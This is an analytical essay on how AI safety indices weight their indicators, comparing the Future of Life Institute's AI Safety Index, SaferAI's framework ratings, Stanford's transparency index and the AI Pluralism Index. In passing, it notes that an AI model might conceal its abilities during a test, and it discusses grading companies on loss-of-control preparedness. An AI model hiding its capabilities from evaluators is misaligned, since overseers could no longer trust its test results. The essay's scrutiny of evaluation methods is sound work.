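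The disadvantage is that reviewers can treat the same missing evidence differently. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published little about governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. Reviewers face a similar choice with the G7's voluntary reporting scheme. The grading sheet lists no submission from the three Chinese companies, with a note that they are not based in a G7 country. A reviewer could count this as a zero or ignore it. The institute supplies a guide to Chinese regulation but leaves the decision to each reviewer.

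The grades for safety frameworks show how much discretion reviewers have in applying the written standard. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, which seems to warrant an F on the institute's scale, but both got a D-. The Future of Life Institute explains that reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing general commitments. Mistral got an F even though it had also signed commitments.

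The institute does not publish individual reviewers' grades. Confidentiality probably makes reviewers franker, especially academics who may want access to a company's models later. But it prevents outsiders from seeing whether a C came from seven reviewers who agreed or a few who disagreed widely. Small differences between companies could easily depend on one reviewer. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could close the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud by raising a single grade from D to D+. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would show how much reviewers disagreed and still protect them.

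Choosing the panel is also a way of choosing weights. The institute says it selects reviewers for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds shape their judgements. Several reviewers have strong public views. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger initiated a widely known statement on extinction risk from AI, and called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results.

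A strict reviewer lowers every company's grade but has less effect on the ranking. The grades themselves still matter, because the institute presents failing grades as a finding and calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain. Different reviewers grade different domains, so stricter grading could explain some of that weakness. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the gap is wide, six of the nine companies failed, and the written standards are meant to keep reviewers consistent.

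A change of panel can also affect comparisons over time. Trager joined for the Summer 2026 edition, in which OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, missing the boundary by 0.02 points. Such a narrow miss is almost no evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

### Why existential safety has its own domain

The institute uses this domain to grade how well companies have prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It looks for a published strategy, monitoring of models used internally, research relevant to extreme risks, and support for outside researchers.

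The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address a strategy for existential risk. It grades companies on theirs because planning for such risks has become "a pressing need", and cites a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers. The institute adds in its grading sheet that several of the companies expect to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within two to five years. Because a failure could be irreversible, the institute thinks a company's strategy should be as ambitious as its plans for the technology.

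The grades support keeping existential safety as a separate domain, since the other five measure something else. Anthropic has a B- for its safety framework and a D+ for existential safety, and Meta has a C- and an F. A company can have a decent procedure for testing its next model without any credible plan for controlling much more capable ones. If the institute dropped the domain, Anthropic's overall score would rise from 2.66 to between 2.85 and 2.93, which is a B-.

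A separate grade is also easier to notice. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) summarised the edition by reporting that Anthropic came first and that the industry was failing to deal with existential threats. Readers could not have learned of the industry's failure from the overall scores.

The institute may understate how much support the domain has outside its circle. Its grading sheet quotes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which calls for preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. The framework is guidance and does not require companies to publish a strategy, but it shows that at least one government treats the risk as a matter for AI governance.

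One objection is that the domain rewards research more than preparation. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. None of the nine companies had published a plan with numerical limits on the risk of losing control. The grading sheet lists 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the others. Research is necessary for a good plan, and outsiders can count papers, but a D+ earned for such work does not mean a company is partly prepared.

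Much of that list comes from AI Lab Watch, whose records the institute used up to July 2025 and then extended. Because the two indices share evidence, their agreement that Anthropic leads is weaker confirmation than if each had collected its own. Reviewers evidently did not just count papers, since OpenAI had 12 fewer than Google DeepMind but got a higher grade.

The domain also overlaps with others. Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do. Reviewers criticised the change under safety frameworks. The institute also describes it in the grading sheet for existential safety and under information sharing, where it compares companies' warnings about extreme risks with their commitments. If reviewers marked Anthropic down in all three domains,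 a single decision lowered its grades in half the index by weight. The change is relevant to all three, but the institute could tell reviewers where to count it.

Another objection comes from people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk, or who think that only some companies are working on systems that could. The institute's description of the strategy indicator assumes that all the companies it assesses aim to build general or superhuman AI. The panel marked Mistral down partly because its leaders downplay such risks, which to a sceptic looks like a penalty for holding an opinion. The usual reply is that a dangerous system would be dangerous whatever its developer believed. Because the institute grades existential safety separately, a sceptic can at least ignore that grade, which would be harder if the same indicators were spread across the other domains.

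Mistral complained about how the institute treats downloadable models. The domain does include some credit for them because, according to the grading sheet, they give outside researchers deep access, but Mistral still received an F.

### Indicators that involve the institute itself

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute organised that letter but does not mention this in its description of the indicator.

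If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, each of these two would make up 1.7% of the total, and full marks instead of zero on one of them would add 0.07 points to a company's overall score. That is enough to affect fifth place, where Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. The difference is too small to matter near the top, where 0.38 points separate Anthropic from OpenAI.

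The institute could drop the indicator for answering the survey and lose very little. Rewarding companies for answering is reasonable, because it is a form of openness and the institute publishes the answers, but these companies already benefit when their answers fill gaps in other domains. Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to share its whistleblowing policy, and Z.ai used it to describe safeguards on internal use that it had not made public. Without the indicator, companies that didn't answer would still get lower grades wherever the public evidence is thin.

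The indicator on the letter is harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits an organisation to restraint, especially when it comes from the leadership. But a company could oppose a ban and still manage its risks carefully, or sign the letter and change nothing. Z.ai got an F for existential safety even though its chief executive signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the three best grades for information sharing, although only a few of their employees signed and none of their leaders did. The reviewers probably gave the letter little weight.

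A third indicator, on companies' positions on AI regulation, is a less direct case. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI policies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, so it may be grading companies on their attitude to laws it supports. But lobbying is observable conduct that can affect everyone's safety, and Hendrycks had wanted AI Lab Watch to count it too. An evaluator without political aims would have good reasons to include this indicator, but it is less clear that it would have good reasons to include the letter.

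The panel provides some protection against these conflicts of interest, because the institute does not give the grades. But the institute does choose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence they see. It could add a sentence beside the indicator stating its role in the letter, so that reviewers could decide how much the signature should count.

### Changes since 2024

In the first edition, in November 2024, a panel of seven graded six companies in six domains. Further editions followed in July 2025 and December 2025. The December edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators, and the Summer 2026 edition kept all 35 and added two. The Future of Life Institute keeps the indicators mostly the same so that readers can follow a company's progress between editions.

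Some of the evidence behind the indicators has also changed. The survey now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to the outside organisations that test their models. A test by a paid contractor may be less independent than one by a government institute. The grading sheets now also refer to AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only as background.

Both new indicators are in the domain of current harms. One covers serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded. The other covers military use, including contracts, policies and safeguards. If the domain's indicators count equally, the additions reduced the share of benchmarks in it from 57% (four of seven) to 44% (four of nine). The domain still has a sixth of the total weight, so the additions took weight only from other indicators within it. If all indicators in the index had equal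 weights, current harms would have grown from 20% of the total to 24.3%, and every other domain would have lost weight.

The additions address a real weakness, since a model can pass a safety benchmark and still harm people. But one reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees and says the domain probably understates hard-to-measure harms, such as effects on mental health, education and the concentration of power. It regards benchmark results as a minimum and plans to cover more of these harms in later editions.

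The new indicators make it harder to compare editions. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and from a D to an F. Its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children, and reviewers cited this when they failed the company on current harms. But xAI also stopped answering the survey, and the institute had just added an indicator for such incidents. The published grades do not show how much xAI's conduct, the missing survey answers and the new indicator each contributed to the fall.

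The sharpest published criticism of the ranking concerns military use. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, saw a contradiction in Anthropic's first place, because the panel had also criticised the company's "questionable military engagements". Those engagements included a reported link between its model Claude and the choice of targets in a strike that hit a girls' school in Iran and killed around 120 pupils. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that the military used Claude in this way, and its chief executive said he did not know. The company had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

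Both judgements can appear in the same index because of the weights. With equal weights inside the domain, military use makes up 1.9% of the total, so even a fall from an A to an F would lower Anthropic's score by only 0.07 points. For such a fall to erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, the indicator would need to make up 9.5% of the total, or 57% of its domain.

Even that assumes OpenAI would lose nothing for its own military work, which includes an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military use, but that reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. An indicator has no single weight if it counts for one company but not its competitors. The institute could prevent this by asking reviewers to grade military use separately for all nine companies.

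## SaferAI's ratings: weights inside weights

SaferAI publishes its weights, unlike the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers each decide privately how much an indicator counts. A reader can therefore trace a company's total back to the sentences in its safety framework that earned the points. The France-based non-profit released the ratings in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues have since set out the full method and rescored xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks during the assessment. The figures below come from this later version, which covers the framework Anthropic published in May 2025 but not the one that replaced it in February 2026.

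### How a framework earns points

SaferAI scores four domains, each worth 25% of the total. Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and models of how a risk could turn into harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and the thresholds at which it considers a model too dangerous for its current safeguards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks on whether they still work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

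The 65 criteria, as SaferAI calls its indicators, are spread unevenly over the four domains:

| Domain | Weight | Criteria | Average weight of a criterion | Domain's weight if all 65 criteria count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 9 | 2.8% | 13.8% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 15 | 1.7% | 23.1% |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 21 | 1.2% | 32.3% |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20 | 1.3% | 30.8% |

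Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible scores: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A framework gets 10% for barely acknowledging a practice, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 90% for comprehensive detail. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing between two middling treatments.

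Firm wording also raises a score, so "we will" rates higher than "we may consider". In February 2025, xAI's framework promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in some situations. The August version dropped the testing commitment and said only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement, and its scores fell on several criteria. Rewarding firm wording suits a document meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do, but it also favours a company that makes a firm promise and breaks it over one that admits it is unsure. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, although its framework said it would share the results. California's SB 53 gives companies a good reason to write "may" instead, because they can be fined for violating their own frameworks.

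For a few criteria, SaferAI takes the better of two routes. A company can earn its score for security measures by describing them precisely (a) and proving that they are sufficient (b), or by having a strong outside body verify them (c). The score is:

max(0.6a + 0.4b, c)

Anthropic scores 50% for description, 25% for proof and 25% for outside verification. The first route gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40%, which becomes its score, and the outside verification adds nothing. Safeguards against misuse follow the same formula. This is close to the opposite of the lowest-score rule, because a weak result on one route doesn't lower the score if the other is strong. That seems fair if both routes provide the same assurance.

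No company scored higher on outside verification than on its own description and proof, for either security or misuse, so the two verification criteria, out of 65 in all, had no effect on any total. xAI lost marks on the misuse verification criterion when it dropped its promise of outside testing. Its own description and proof for misuse scored 19%, so the loss lowered its total through that criterion only if the old promise had scored more than 19%.

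### Working out one criterion's weight

SaferAI arranges its criteria as a tree. Each domain splits into branches, most branches split again, and the weights at every split add up to 100%. A criterion's weight in the total score is the product of all the weights on the path down to it.

Criterion 2.1.1.1 asks whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. It sits in risk analysis and evaluation (25% of the total), under setting a risk tolerance (35% of that domain), under defining the tolerance (80% of that branch), where it has a one-third share:

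0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.33 ≈ 0.023

So the criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total score. Meta scores 75% on it for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, which adds about 1.75 points to its total. Google DeepMind scores 10% for referring to "severe harm" without defining it, which adds about 0.2 points.

The same calculation gives very different weights elsewhere in the tree:

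| Criterion | Path | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main risks known from research | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5.00% |
| Will halt development if safeguards fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
| Has a board committee that oversees risk | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.50% |
| Defines acceptable risk in words | 25% × 35% × 80% × 33% | 2.33% |
| Has an executive risk officer | 25% × 20% × 16.7% | 0.83% |
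| Shares information with other companies and governments | 25% × 5% × 33% | 0.42% |
| Will not interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.19% |

SaferAI gives a board committee three times the weight of an executive risk officer. Each belongs to a branch that makes up 20% of the governance domain, but the committee shares its branch with one other criterion and the officer with five. If SaferAI added a third oversight criterion to the committee's branch and split the weight equally, the committee's share of the overall score would fall from 2.5% to 1.7%, even if nobody had decided that boards matter less. Nearly every branch of the governance domain divides its weight equally, which looks more like a default than a judgement about importance. These weights can have a large effect on a low-scoring company. South Korea's Naver scores 10 points in total, and 2.25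 of them come from the sentence that gives its board or risk committee the final decision.

An item's weight also depends on how deep it sits in the tree. The promise not to interfere with outside evaluators is a small part of a small branch on transparency, so it carries about a twenty-seventh of the weight of covering known risks. All twelve companies score 0% on it, and Stelling and colleagues list its absence among the main gaps in risk treatment. Yet a company that made the promise in exemplary form would gain less than a fifth of a point, which would usually disappear in rounding. The score therefore gives companies almost no reason to make the promise, even if the raters criticize its absence prominently in the accompanying text.

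Some criteria also build on one another. Three equally weighted criteria cover how a company defines acceptable risk. The first requires a definition in words, the second a partly numerical definition, and the third a fully numerical one (such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage). A company that describes its risk tolerance perfectly, but only in words, therefore gets a third of the points for this branch. No company scores above 10% on the second criterion, and all score 0% on the third.

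Nine criteria, on which no company scores above 10%, together carry about 13% of the total weight. Every company loses roughly 12 or 13 points on them, and they can separate two companies by at most 1.3 points. SaferAI is probably right to keep them, because dropping them would raise the totals and hide what the whole industry lacks. But when a company scores 20%, a large part of the missing 80 points is missing for all its competitors too.

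Nested weights are also easy to get wrong. One branch covers the signs a company uses to tell how dangerous a model has become. Naver scores 10%, 0% and 0% on the branch's three criteria, so no weighted average could exceed 10%, but the published table gives it 15%. The stated weights give 4.5%. NVIDIA and Cohere have similar discrepancies. Each discrepancy changes the total by only about half a point, and readers can find them only because SaferAI publishes the component scores and weights.

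### Borrowed criteria, home-made weights

SaferAI takes its criteria from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Three of the framework's six authors also worked on the ratings, so the standard SaferAI applies is partly its own earlier work. The ratings also include many practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues.

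There is a good argument for borrowing from these industries, which have managed the risk of rare disasters for decades and learned to keep the people who assess a risk separate from those who profit from taking it. If AI companies say their products could cause a catastrophe, it is reasonable to ask them for similar assurance. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores are natural in such a young field.

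The comparison has limits, some of which they list. Aviation improved by studying its accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible. An AI model might also conceal its abilities during a test, which an aircraft does not do. A numerical risk tolerance requires a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and many AI risks have no accepted method for this. The borrowed standards therefore fit some domains better than others. A company could appoint a risk officer next month, but it may be unable to credibly estimate the chance of losing control of a model.

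Even where the borrowing works, it supports the choice of criteria but gives little basis for their weights. Nuclear regulation may show that an operator should define acceptable risk and justify how it did so, but not that the definition deserves 80% of a branch and the process 20%. Broad support among experts has the same limitation, since they can agree that two practices are worthwhile but disagree about which matters more. Stelling and colleagues say they based the weights on their own assessment of each criterion's importance. They describe no survey or other procedure for setting them, and give no reason for weighting the four domains equally.

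*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote in 2024, avoids the problem by leaving its criteria unweighted. It has seven criteria, made more concrete by 21 indicators, and a grader gives each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung admit that the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. Leaving them unweighted is defensible for readers who want to know where a framework is weak, but less useful for comparing twelve companies, because that involves 84 grades, and readers who combine them will tend to count them equally by default.

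SaferAI's approach has the advantage that critics can point to a number and propose another. Its criteria are also more specific. Stelling and colleagues object that a broad quality such as "robustness" leaves open what a company should do. They expect frameworks that score well on their 65 criteria to score well on broader rubrics too. Applying both to the same documents would test this.

### Results for twelve companies

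All twelve companies had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a framework, and did so.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
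| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Although the domains have equal weights, some affect the differences between companies' totals more than others. Governance scores range from 7% to 49%, so they can create a gap of up to 10.5 points between two companies' totals. Scores for risk analysis and evaluation range only from 5% to 28%, which limits the gap to 5.75 points. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it gains 3.5 points on OpenAI in governance, and it would lose first place if governance had a somewhat lower weight.

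A one-point lead can also depend on a single judgement. OpenAI scores 50% on the criterion that companies must justify leaving out any of the main risks, which is worth 5% of the total. A score of 75% would have added 1.25 points and put OpenAI first.

Google DeepMind scores only 10% on the same criterion, although it appears to satisfy the checklist. A company can apparently do so either by justifying any omissions or by covering all the listed risks and breaking down loss of control into more specific ones. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all the risks, and they credit it with breaking down loss of control further. Perhaps the scorers found the breakdown too thin. A score of 75% would have added 3.25 points, putting Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta and almost level with G42. Heavily weighted criteria therefore need especially clear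 scoring rules.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who graded frameworks under the same four headings, also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But they gave Anthropic a B-, which sounds far better than SaferAI's 34%. The evidence dates differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the scales. The institute gives a C for a basic framework, while SaferAI reserves high marks for what a mature high-risk industry would do. The two results are therefore compatible, since SaferAI's percentages don't correspond to school grades.

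### The peer ceiling

To show that higher scores are feasible, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combine these scores with the usual weights. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but few companies use them, while there may be no company that has worked out how to do risk analysis well. This is plausible, but some of the difference could come from how the scoring was divided. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the other three domains. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency between companies, but this would not necessarily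 reveal that one of the first two was more generous.

The ceiling is a weighted average, so it changes with the weights. It would be 58% if governance counted for 40% and the other domains for 20% each, and 51% if risk analysis and evaluation counted for 40% instead. Giving all 65 criteria the same weight would hardly change it, to about 55%, because the effects of extra weight on governance and extra weight on criteria where everyone does badly roughly cancel out. The claim that companies could do much better by copying one another therefore holds even if the weights change quite a lot.

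The ceiling's use of the highest scores raises a more serious doubt. The highest of twelve scores is more likely than the others to reflect generous scoring, so the ceiling is probably a little too high. Adding a thirteenth company could raise the ceiling but not lower it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less capable models may be more willing to make an ambitious promise because it does not expect to have to keep it soon.

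### What the scores leave out, and G42

The ratings reward a framework for describing a process, even if the process is poor. A company can define a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities but set it too high to catch anything, or promise an outside audit and hire a weak auditor. SaferAI also gives no credit for good practice that a company leaves out of its framework. Its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published. SaferAI later narrowed the scope to frameworks, partly because large companies publish more, and partly because a research paper may describe a one-off experiment, whereas a framework is a continuing commitment. Because of this change, the two sets of ratings are not comparable.

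The scores are also out of date. The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026 all five of the frontier companies had published and updated fuller frameworks. Anthropic's new version dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic had scored 50% on the criterion for halting development, which carries 3.25% of the total weight. If that score fell to zero, Anthropic's total would drop by 1.6 points, more than its lead over OpenAI, though other changes in the new version could make up for that.

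SaferAI also helped to write one of the frameworks it rates, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The framework belongs to G42, a technology group based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 scores 90% on five criteria, and no other company reaches 90% on as many. It is the only company with a full risk committee at management level, which adds 1.4 points to its score. These results could arise without biased scoring. If an organisation that believes in management risk committees advises a company, the company's framework will probably include one and then gain points for it on the organisation's checklist.

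Leaving G42 out would lower the peer ceiling by only about 1.5 points, but G42's own rank is harder to trust. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so anyone can check G42's 65. Still, it would have been better for somebody outside SaferAI to score that framework.

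## Transparency as a domain: two public indices and the problem of undisclosed practice

Outside evaluators such as SaferAI can only score what they can find, so they miss good practices that companies don't publish. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by scoring disclosure itself, and the AI Pluralism Index reports how much of its evidence is missing. Neither has a domain for existential safety, so a company could score well on both without any plan for keeping control of much more capable AI.

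### One point for each disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of Stanford's index. It came out in December 2025, covers 13 companies and has 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators are grouped into three domains. The upstream domain covers what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. The model domain covers the model's properties, risks and release. The downstream domain covers how people use the model and how the company deals with problems after release.

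Two members of the team separately gave each company a 0 or a 1 on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then had a week to respond. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average during this stage, mostly because companies clarified or added to what they had disclosed.

A company earns a point for disclosing enough information, regardless of what it discloses. It gets the point on data workers' pay and conditions whether it treats those workers well or badly, and even if it states that it does not know. But some indicators require specific details. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes xAI's statement that it trained Grok 3 with ten times the computing power of earlier leading models. xAI got no point for this because the indicator requires an absolute figure. It did get a point for disclosing that it supplied the computing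 power itself.

All the indicators count equally, so a domain's weight is the number of indicators in it: 34% for upstream, 30% for model and 36% for downstream. The team replaced or changed 91 of the 100 indicators for this edition, yet no domain's weight moved by more than three percentage points. Within the domains, training data has 20% of the total weight, computing power and its environmental effects have 9%, risks have 5% and accountability has 3%. These weights are reasonable for an index that serves journalists, customers and investors as well as policymakers, but someone interested only in safety would probably choose different ones.

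The next table compares seven companies' totals with their points on two groups of indicators, calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues publish. The first group covers computing power and most of the indicators on training data. The second covers risks, safeguards, and monitoring after release.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Training data and computing power (of 26) | Risks, safeguards and monitoring (of 22) |
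|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 26 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 16 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 2 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, but IBM is not a frontier developer. It says one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, so it has fewer dangerous capabilities to manage and probably fewer commercial secrets to protect. OpenAI has 17 points on risks, safeguards and monitoring and DeepSeek has two, but DeepSeek's total is only three points lower, so reading the totals as safety scores would make the two companies look similar.

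Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends less on the choice of weights. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, for paying outsiders who find flaws in its AI and for disclosing how long it keeps users' data. Both indicators are in the downstream domain, where Anthropic still leads, so no choice of weights for the three domains could put OpenAI ahead. Weights on individual indicators could, as in the last column of the table, where OpenAI leads by a point because of the indicator on paying outsiders.

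The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the index. Seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public sources with the help of an AI agent. On 8 to 17 indicators per company, the agent found information that the researchers had overlooked, and on 4 to 16 it missed information that they had found. Both may have missed some disclosures, so a company could score 0 on an indicator even though it had published the information.

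The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies stopped publishing information they used to publish, but Wan and colleagues also made several indicators stricter, so the fall doesn't only reflect a change in companies' conduct.

### The Pluralism Index and its missing evidence

The AI Pluralism Index has four domains, each weighted at 25%. Participatory governance covers whether people outside the company can influence its decisions and see what happened to their suggestions. Inclusivity and diversity includes languages, accessibility and who takes part in design. Transparency covers documentation of a model's purpose, data and limits, and accountability covers audits, incident handling and ways to appeal.

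Most indicators score 0, 0.5 or 1. Where an indicator is a count, such as the number of languages a product supports, Mushkani uses a logarithm so that a few very high numbers do not dominate:

score = min(1, log(1 + c) / log(1 + r))

Here c is the company's count and r is the 95th percentile among the organisations in that release. If r is 31, a company with 7 languages scores 0.6 and one with 15 scores 0.8. Going from 0.8 to 1.0 takes another 16 languages.

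In all four domains, a practice earns credit only if it leaves a public record. Transparency therefore affects much more of the score than its stated 25% weight, and scores depend heavily on how missing records are treated.

The less evidence there is, the further apart Mushkani's three figures lie. If an evaluator finds evidence on only four of ten equally weighted indicators, with an average score of 0.5, they are:

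| Treatment of the six unknown indicators | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 2 / 10 | 0.2 |
| Left out | 2 / 4 | 0.5 |
| Count as 1 | (2 + 6) / 10 | 0.8 |

Mushkani defines coverage as the share of indicators with evidence, which is 40% here. The gap between the lowest and highest scores always equals the missing share, in this case 0.6. If the indicators count equally, no choice of weights can narrow that gap, so the evaluator has to find more evidence.

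Leaving indicators out also changes the weights. Each of the ten indicators was supposed to have 10% of the weight, but the four known ones now have 25% each. Another company might have evidence on a different four, so the two companies' scores would be based on different indicators. The Pluralism Index averages the known indicators within each domain first, so if only one indicator in a domain is known, it makes up a quarter of the company's overall score.

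Leaving unknown items out of the average can also reward secrecy. If the four known scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, a company can raise its average from 0.5 to 0.67 by removing the document that earned the 0. Counting unknowns as 0 removes this advantage, because the score stays at 0.2. Counting them as 1 would reward a company for publishing nothing, so that figure only makes sense as an upper limit. Mushkani recommends that organisations buying AI systems use the lowest figure along with minimum scores, and that researchers use the middle figure with the full range.

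These rules depend on a clear distinction between an unknown and a zero, which is harder to make than the formulas suggest. The index's general scoring guide gives an indicator 0 if there is no verifiable document, but the formulas treat unknown evidence as missing. If the evaluator in the example decided that two of the six unknowns were really zeros, the middle score would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and coverage would rise to 60%, without any change by the company.

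Mushkani collected evidence for the pilot from May to September 2025. OpenAI scored highest, at 0.32, followed by Anthropic at 0.20. Google DeepMind, Mistral and Stability AI scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta and UNICEF's innovation office each scored about 0.14. These scores exclude missing evidence. Coverage was about 40% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic, and median coverage was about 18%.

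If we assume that each company's coverage was the same in all four domains, we can estimate its scores under the other two rules:

| Company | Unknowns count as 0 | Unknowns left out (published) | Unknowns count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

OpenAI leads under the first two rules and Anthropic under the third. Their ranges overlap almost completely, so OpenAI's lead of 0.12 is weak evidence that it involves the public more than Anthropic does. Mushkani describes the early comparisons as a baseline rather than a definitive ranking, which seems right.

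Stanford's index mostly avoids this problem because it measures disclosure. When xAI publishes nothing about its training data, the 0 reflects its lack of transparency, but not publishing is much weaker evidence about how carefully xAI handles the data.

### Why a safety score might include transparency

The public's right to know what powerful companies do is one reason to include transparency. Wan and colleagues call transparency "an essential public good" for companies with this much influence. On this view, it deserves some weight even where it doesn't improve safety, and so do Stanford's indicators on data workers and energy use. But a composite score that includes them measures something broader than safety and should be named accordingly.

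Another reason is that publication lets outsiders find mistakes, which supports giving weight only to disclosures that someone can check. Twelve of the 13 companies in Stanford's index published evaluations of what their models could do, but only two also published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four companies published evaluations of their models' risks by the time of release, and only IBM let outsiders reproduce them. An index that values transparency as a check on safety should put most of the weight on tests that others can repeat, because outsiders can check little from a table of results alone.

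Evaluators also need published evidence to score the other domains. If transparency matters for this reason, giving it a separate domain counts it twice. Two hypothetical companies show how this works. Company D's practices deserve 60 in both risk mitigation and governance, but it publishes only half the evidence, so an evaluator who counts missing evidence as zero gives it 30 in each. Company E's practices deserve 40 in both, and it publishes everything. In a third domain for transparency, D scores 50 and E scores 100.

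| Equally weighted domains | Evidence | Company D | Company E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk mitigation and governance | Public documents | 30 | 40 |
| Risk mitigation and governance | Full inspection | 60 | 40 |
| The same two plus transparency | Public documents | 36.7 | 60 |
| The same two plus transparency | Full inspection | 56.7 | 60 |

Without a transparency domain, D loses first place because of its secrecy but regains it after an inspection. Adding the domain increases E's lead from 10 points to 23.3 and keeps E ahead even after an inspector confirms that D manages its risks better. The AI Safety Index could have a similar effect, because it has a domain for information sharing and its other five domains also depend heavily on what companies publish.

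D deserves some penalty for not publishing. If companies lost no points for withholding evidence, they would publish only what flattered them. The public also can't check D's work, even after one inspector has seen it. But counting missing evidence as zero already gives D a strong reason to publish, since doing so could double its scores in the other two domains.

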